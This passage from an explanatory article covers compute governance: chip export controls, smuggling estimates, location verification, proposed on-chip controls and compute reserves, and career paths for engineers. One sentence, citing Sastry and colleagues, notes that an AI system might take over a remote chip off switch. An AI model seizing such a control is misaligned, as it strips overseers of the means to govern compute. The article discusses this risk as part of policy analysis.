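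The new rule is stricter than Heim and Egan's proposal because it covers every company headquartered in China. Like their proposal, it includes a usage threshold. Officials will decide applications case by case.

### Smuggling

None of these rules affects chips that reach China illegally. Smugglers generally use intermediary companies and lie about who the final customer is. In 2025 Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody observes the trade directly. If all 140,000 were H100s in one place, they could handle four simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each. Smuggled chips are presumably scattered among many buyers, so the real effect on frontier training is smaller.

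Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chips being diverted. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate hearing that he now believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. He also said Nvidia had complied with export controls, and Newsweek reported that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by the company.

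Smuggling weakens the claim that compute is excludable, but doesn't refute it. Buyers of smuggled chips have to pay more, can't count on repairs and have trouble assembling large clusters. But a government can't subtract smuggled chips from its count if its estimates of how many there are differ by a factor of ten or more.

### Checking where a chip is

Location verification might narrow that range. A trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip replies with a signature made from a secret key stored inside it. The server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so

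distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 kilometres away and can't be in China. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't speed it up. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. A smuggler wouldn't install it, so the check would have to be compulsory to work for enforcement.

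The method also depends on the key staying secret, and Heim is cautious about that. He said that policymakers "just always love hardware" and assume it will work, but he thinks everything eventually gets broken and the only question is the cost. His example was Nvidia's attempt in 2021 to make its gaming cards bad at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The cards detected mining from how it used their memory, and slowed themselves down. Nvidia then accidentally published software that removed the limit, hackers stole some of its source code in 2022, and people found ways around the restriction.

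AI would be a harder case, because Ethereum mining used one known algorithm, while AI developers change theirs all the time. The people trying to break the mechanism might also work for a government. If a country sold chips to a rival because it trusted an on-chip limit, and the rival removed the limit, the seller could not get the chips back.

Sastry and colleagues discuss more ambitious proposals, including chips that communicate at full speed only with a fixed group of other chips, which would prevent large clusters, and chips that stop working unless a regulator renews their licence. They call these ideas highly speculative and warn that criminals, or an AI system, might take over a remote off switch. Location checks carry less of this risk if they only report where a chip is and can't disable it. Heim was more optimistic about on-chip mechanisms in rented data centres, where the customer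 can't touch the hardware and the provider can reset it after each rental.

### China's reasons to build its own chips

Every restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from Chinese suppliers. Sastry and colleagues warn that this could eventually produce a separate supply chain that the United States and its allies could not influence. The Chinese government has its own reasons for wanting one. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told the largest technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. So selling China more chips would probably not end its effort to build a separate supply chain, though it might slow that effort by leaving Chinese chipmakers with fewer customers.

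Heim was more confident about the controls on chipmaking equipment than about those on chips, which he called "more debatable", though on balance he supported both. He would have preferred a treaty. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that compute is useful for enforcing an agreement because it can be withheld, but is contested for the same reason, since some countries already use export controls. This is a problem for Heim's larger project, because a worldwide registry of chips would need China's cooperation, and China has seen the United States use the same information to decide what China may not have.

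### Subsidising compute

Governments can also give compute to groups they want to encourage. Heim mentioned academics, who could act as a counterweight to companies but can't afford the clusters that companies use. Sastry and colleagues add developers of defensive tools, such as AI for computer security, and countries in the Global South, which have few large data centres.

Britain's AI Research Resource gives researchers time on public supercomputers. Its flagship, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips that each calculate about as fast as an H100. One project using the whole machine for 90 days could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold and about a sixth of California's. But many projects share the machine. Colossus 2, the largest private data centre, has about 275 times Isambard-AI's capacity. Academics can use the British programme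 to study and test models, but it is too small for them to compete with the leading companies.

Larger schemes would give much more power to whoever runs them. Sastry and colleagues describe a "compute reserve", in which governments would buy most of the world's leading AI chips and release them at a pace they considered safe. That could slow AI development without banning anything. It would also let a few officials decide how fast AI advances, and a company or party with influence over them could deny chips to its competitors. Sastry and colleagues suggest safeguards such as judicial review, public reporting and applying the scheme only to industrial-scale compute. These would help in a country with independent courts, but an international body might not be subject to any court.

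### The nuclear comparison

People who favour international control of compute often point to nuclear technology, where governments have tracked a dangerous material for decades. Sastry and colleagues compare training a model to enriching uranium. Both need expensive facilities that outsiders have some chance of finding, and both can lead to useful or harmful products. Inspectors count nuclear material and check the records, much as they could with a chip registry. Compute even has an advantage, because some steps in chipmaking have only one manufacturer, while each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59.

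The comparison with uranium fails in several places. Detectors can find uranium at a border because it is radioactive, but chips are not. Enriched uranium has few uses, whereas the same cluster can train a medical model or a dangerous one. Knowing how to design a bomb is of little use without the material, but anyone who obtains a trained AI model can use it without the compute needed to train it. The amount of material needed for a bomb also stays roughly the same (the International Atomic Energy Agency has long counted 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as a significant quantity), while the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling.

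Heim borrowed the idea of a "compute bank" from the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan. A country that loses its normal supply can buy reactor fuel there, which gives it less reason to enrich uranium itself. In the Wiblin and Harris interview, Heim described a compute bank as the most extreme version of the move to rented compute, in which an international agency would run a group of data centres and manage access for the developers of frontier models. He added that he was not saying it was a good idea.

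The fuel bank is an emergency reserve and doesn't interfere with the ordinary market. A compute bank could supervise frontier development only if developers had no other way to get enough chips, so the United States and China would both have to give up their largest private clusters or open them to the agency. The agency could cut off a reckless developer in minutes, which is harder to do with fuel already in a reactor. But it could also cut off a country just as quickly over an unrelated political dispute, and a country that feared this would want to keep some of its own chips.

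## How does an engineer enter compute-governance work?

Several obstacles to enforcing rules on compute are engineering problems, such as redesigned chips and location checks that a smuggler might defeat. Heim argued in 2023 that think tanks, governments and AI companies lacked people who could work on them.

Heim gave his most detailed career advice near the end of the Wiblin and Harris interview. High Impact Engineers' *AI compute governance with Lennart Heim*, a podcast episode for engineers, has about 20 minutes on who suits the work, how to find out whether you do, and how to choose between governance and technical research. In May 2025, he described the work in a talk at a Washington event run by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit.

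### Three tasks

Heim (2025), in *Day 2 Opening Remarks*, divided technical AI governance into three tasks.

One option is to study what is happening. Heim began his career this way, by measuring the growth in training compute. At the time of the podcast, he and his colleagues had just published a database of over 700 supercomputers. This kind of work doesn't involve judging whether a trend is good.

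Another task is to design policy based on the trends. If AI clusters will need many more gigawatts, somebody has to work out where the United States could build the data centres and how to handle permits. Much of Heim's work at RAND compared the United States with China, for example on the number and quality of AI chips each country makes.

The remaining task is to build mechanisms that make a policy enforceable. Engineers at the event had brought GPUs to demonstrate their ideas. Heim asked them for more work on verification, ways to check what a company or country has done with its chips without taking its word for it. "Trusting the math is sometimes better than trusting the people," he said, and noted that Cold War agreements had depended on verification. He also admitted that being good is not a technical property of an AI system, so mathematics can settle only part of the question.

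*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024), which Heim co-authored, similarly defines the field as technical work that identifies where to intervene, assesses the options, and designs mechanisms for enforcement or compliance.

### Where should the threshold sit?

In the Wiblin and Harris interview, Heim described a question he likes to ask. Here are the specifications of a chip; where would you set the threshold for controlling it, if your goal is to dampen a race between AI developers? He didn't answer it himself, and said only that it involves a long chain of considerations. The chain might look like this:

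| Step | Knowledge it needs |
|---|---|
| Define success, such as a rival needing two more years to finish a run of a certain size | International relations, AI forecasting |
| Decide whether to slow training, inference or both | How developers train and run models |
| Choose which property of the chip to limit | AI chip architecture |
| Calculate what a buyer loses by using chips just under the limit | Sizing of clusters: chips, connections, power |
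| Find out who else the limit affects, and how a chipmaker could design around it | Chip markets, semiconductor supply chain |
| Predict the rival's response and decide when to revise the limit | Economics, China studies, export law |

The fourth step is the easiest to quantify. Under the main US limit of 4,800 TPP, the best permitted chip performs about 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 107,000 of these chips, 3.3 times as many as the 32,500 H100s needed for the same run.

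The increase in electricity use could be smaller than that. If each slower chip draws 400 watts, together they use 43 megawatts, compared with 23 for the H100s. Heim noted in his 2025 talk that China may have better options than the United States for adding power to its grid, so this part of the penalty might not matter much there. Imposing the tenfold penalty Heim has suggested would require lowering the limit to about 1,580 TPP, which would also restrict many gaming cards.

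An engineer can work out what a limit costs the buyer, but not whether it would slow the race. A leader with a longer lead might spend the extra time on safety testing, or might not. The restricted country might give up, or it might decide that it is in a race after all and put more money into its own chips. Engineers have no special insight into how Beijing will react. Heim's advice was to team up with other people instead of trying to master every step, and he said he'd had a blast working with lawyers and people who think about treaties.

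### What to learn, and in what order

Wiblin asked what a listener under 30 should study. Heim suggested electrical engineering with a focus on computer engineering, because he wanted more people who understood how AI chips work "to a good degree". But in his reading list, which he last updated substantially in November 2023, he includes a series on chip architecture and comments that deep knowledge is probably irrelevant for most projects, though some helps in classifying new inventions. The calculation above supports that comment, since it needed only a chip's speed and power consumption.

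Heim also wanted people who know the semiconductor supply chain, because whoever writes export controls has to know which steps are critical now and which will be critical next. He was especially short of people who had trained large models. They know how many chips a cluster needs, how to connect them and how much energy they use, and Heim said he needed those details when writing policy. Staff at AI companies often can't share them because they're confidential, so someone who leaves such a company for governance work brings rare knowledge.

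Information security matters because, as Heim writes in the reading list, restricting access to compute is no use if people can hack into the cluster. In the interview, he added that governance researchers were themselves handling more and more confidential material and needed protection.

Verification work uses cryptography. The reading list includes a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit, which Heim calls one of the most thorough for monitoring compute. Each chip would occasionally record a hash of the model in its memory. A hash is a short fingerprint that identifies a file without revealing its contents. The developer would later show an inspector the records of the training run, and the inspector could recompute a small part of the run to check whether the result matched the hash.

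Heim recommended learning the technical side first because he thinks it is easier to add governance to engineering than the reverse. He also values how engineers solve problems more than any specific knowledge they have. A compiler engineer understands how software becomes instructions for a chip, which is useful for export controls even though the work doesn't involve writing compilers. The main evidence for this order is Heim's own experience, and he acknowledged that his background might lead him to overemphasise technical skills. He agreed that lawyers and economists have plenty to do, and Wiblin remarked that a 50-year-old lawyer is unlikely to go back for a computer science degree.

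### The translator

Heim described much of his work as translation. He talked to engineers, worked out what their knowledge meant for governance, and took a recommendation to policy people. The position can be uncomfortable. He was too technical for international relations specialists and too political for the engineers, and few institutions had a place for him.

The experts consulted for 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance*, a 2026 career review, also considered this one of the most useful skills. Most decision makers are generalists who need someone to explain what a compute threshold means in practice. *Techies Wanted*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a second-hand example of an influential policymaker who did not know that fine-tuning (adjusting a finished model with further training) takes a small fraction of the compute used in the original training. After learning this,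 the policymaker came to favour restrictions on releasing some models openly.

The story is meant to encourage engineers, but it also shows how much influence a translator has. Officials who can't check an explanation depend on the translator to mention any facts that count against it.

### Ways to test the fit

Heim told people with technical jobs to start reading, pick an open question and work on it. They could then use a sabbatical or a long holiday to try the work properly, perhaps through a fellowship or a placement at a think tank or in Congress. Anyone who dislikes the work can go back to engineering. He mentioned TechCongress, which places technical people with members of Congress, and said many of them leave because companies like Google offer better conditions.

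Open questions are easier to find now than at the time of the interview, when Heim promised to publish his own list within two months. His reading list still has a to-do note where the updated list of questions should go, but it links to older collections, including *AI Governance Needs Technical Work*, a 2022 post by Mauricio Baker. Reuel and colleagues published a newer catalogue in 2024.

Heim recommended GovAI's fellowship, which now runs in London and Washington. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* and *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* describe the same selection process: a written application with a 20-minute reasoning test, a paid work test, and an interview with reference checks. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, runs a similar fellowship. According to IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, its mentors in 2026 included Baker on verification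 and Onni Aarne on compute policy. The *ERA:AI Winter 2027 Fellowship* in Cambridge, England, has a separate track for technical AI governance.

| Programme | Place and dates | Pay | Visas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, UK | London, 18 January to 9 April 2027 | £12,000 | Sponsors them |
| GovAI, US | Washington, 18 January to 9 April 2027 | $21,000 | Fellows must already have the right to work |
| IAPS | Washington, London or remote, 22 February to 14 May 2027 | $18,000, or $24,000 for senior fellows, plus $3,000 in either city | No work visas |
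| ERA:AI | Cambridge, ten weeks | £10,000 | Offers support |

MATS's *Policy and Governance* describes another option, a research programme in Berkeley whose latest round finished on 4 December.

An engineer who starts looking in December 2026 has missed the GovAI and IAPS deadlines. GovAI closed applications for its summer 2027 fellowships on 22 November. If it keeps to the same calendar, its next deadline will be around July 2027, for a start in January 2028. That leaves half a year to read and work on an open question, which would also give the engineer work to show in an application.

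Neither GovAI nor IAPS states an acceptance rate in its call for applications. GovAI had a record 74 fellows in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and IAPS expects to take up to 45, but it is hard to estimate an applicant's chances without knowing how many people apply.

### Heim's own route

Heim studied computer engineering and developed embedded systems, the small computers inside other devices. He told Wiblin that he thought AI was important, but the only way he could see for a hardware engineer to contribute was to build better AI chips. That seemed bad to him, so he dropped the subject.

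Later he came across an OpenAI blog post with a chart of training compute rising exponentially. He searched for "AI and compute" and found very little. At first he thought he must be wrong about compute's importance, because otherwise the smart people in the field would have covered it. When he asked why nobody was working on compute, people asked whether he would like to.

Wiblin was not surprised by the gap. The field had only a few dozen people at most, so it was unlikely that any of them both knew hardware and wanted to start a research programme. Heim also learned that others had looked into compute before him, but they had got stuck or had gone into government and stopped discussing it in public.

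Heim concluded that people should try out a neglected idea and ask for feedback, even if nobody else seems interested. The advice is reasonable because trying takes little effort. But his success isn't strong evidence for it, since podcasts rarely interview people who pursued a neglected idea and found there was good reason to neglect it. Compute governance is also no longer neglected, so a newcomer with a background in chips would now have to find a narrower problem within it. Heim recommended verification in 2025.

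### Pay, security and the claim of scarcity

Heim commented on drafts of the 2026 career review, which is more open about the drawbacks than he was in 2023. 80,000 Hours strongly recommends the path but warns that it pays much less than industry and that the gap widens with seniority. Jobs that depend on government money, political appointments or short contracts are less secure. Some US government posts require citizenship, and some in military or intelligence settings also require a security clearance. People who like building things may spend more of their time writing and talking.

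80,000 Hours is confident that there are far more open roles than qualified people to fill them, though it gives no count. It also reports that even a bachelor's degree in computer science is often highly valued in Washington. 80,000 Hours' *The case for taking your technical expertise to the field of AI* made nearly the same point two years earlier, based on conversations with people who worked in Washington. These are informed opinions, but they come from an organisation that exists to steer people into such careers. Heim's view isn't independent support either, because he helped to review the article.

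The supply of people has meanwhile grown a lot. Heim estimated that 200 to 300 people attended the 2025 event, in a field that had been a niche four or five years before. GovAI's research team grew from 11 to 17 people that year. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* counts 129 alumni of a single AI safety programme. Heim still told his audience that there were not nearly enough people for the size of the problem.

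There is little hiring evidence from 2026, and it doesn't clearly show that employers want engineers. In November GovAI listed operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and policy engagement professionals among the most sought-after people in the field, but it was advertising a fellowship for them at the time. IAPS doesn't expect its fellows to have technical expertise.

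Government may be different. GovAI's annual report describes expertise there as "uncomfortably scarce", and 80,000 Hours expects many new regulatory jobs that deal with hardware. The new US rule on remote access should increase the need for this expertise, because officials have to judge applications case by case. But low salaries and citizenship rules probably cause some of the shortage, and more fellowships won't fix those.

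*Building technology to drive AI governance*, another forum post, disputes the advice. It argues that engineers who switch to policy often give up their main advantage to enter a crowded field, and should build tools for measuring AI systems instead. Heim would count much of this tool-building as governance work, so the disagreement is mainly about engineers who stop building and become advisers.

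AI tools may change the balance again. GovAI's annual report describes a randomised trial in which AI raised productivity by 34 to 140 per cent on most of the legal tasks tested. Policy research is also largely reading long documents and drafting, so gains of a similar kind are likely, and today's models are better than those in the trial. A model can do the cluster arithmetic in the threshold exercise within seconds. It is less useful for finding facts that AI companies keep confidential or persuading an official to rely on the answer.
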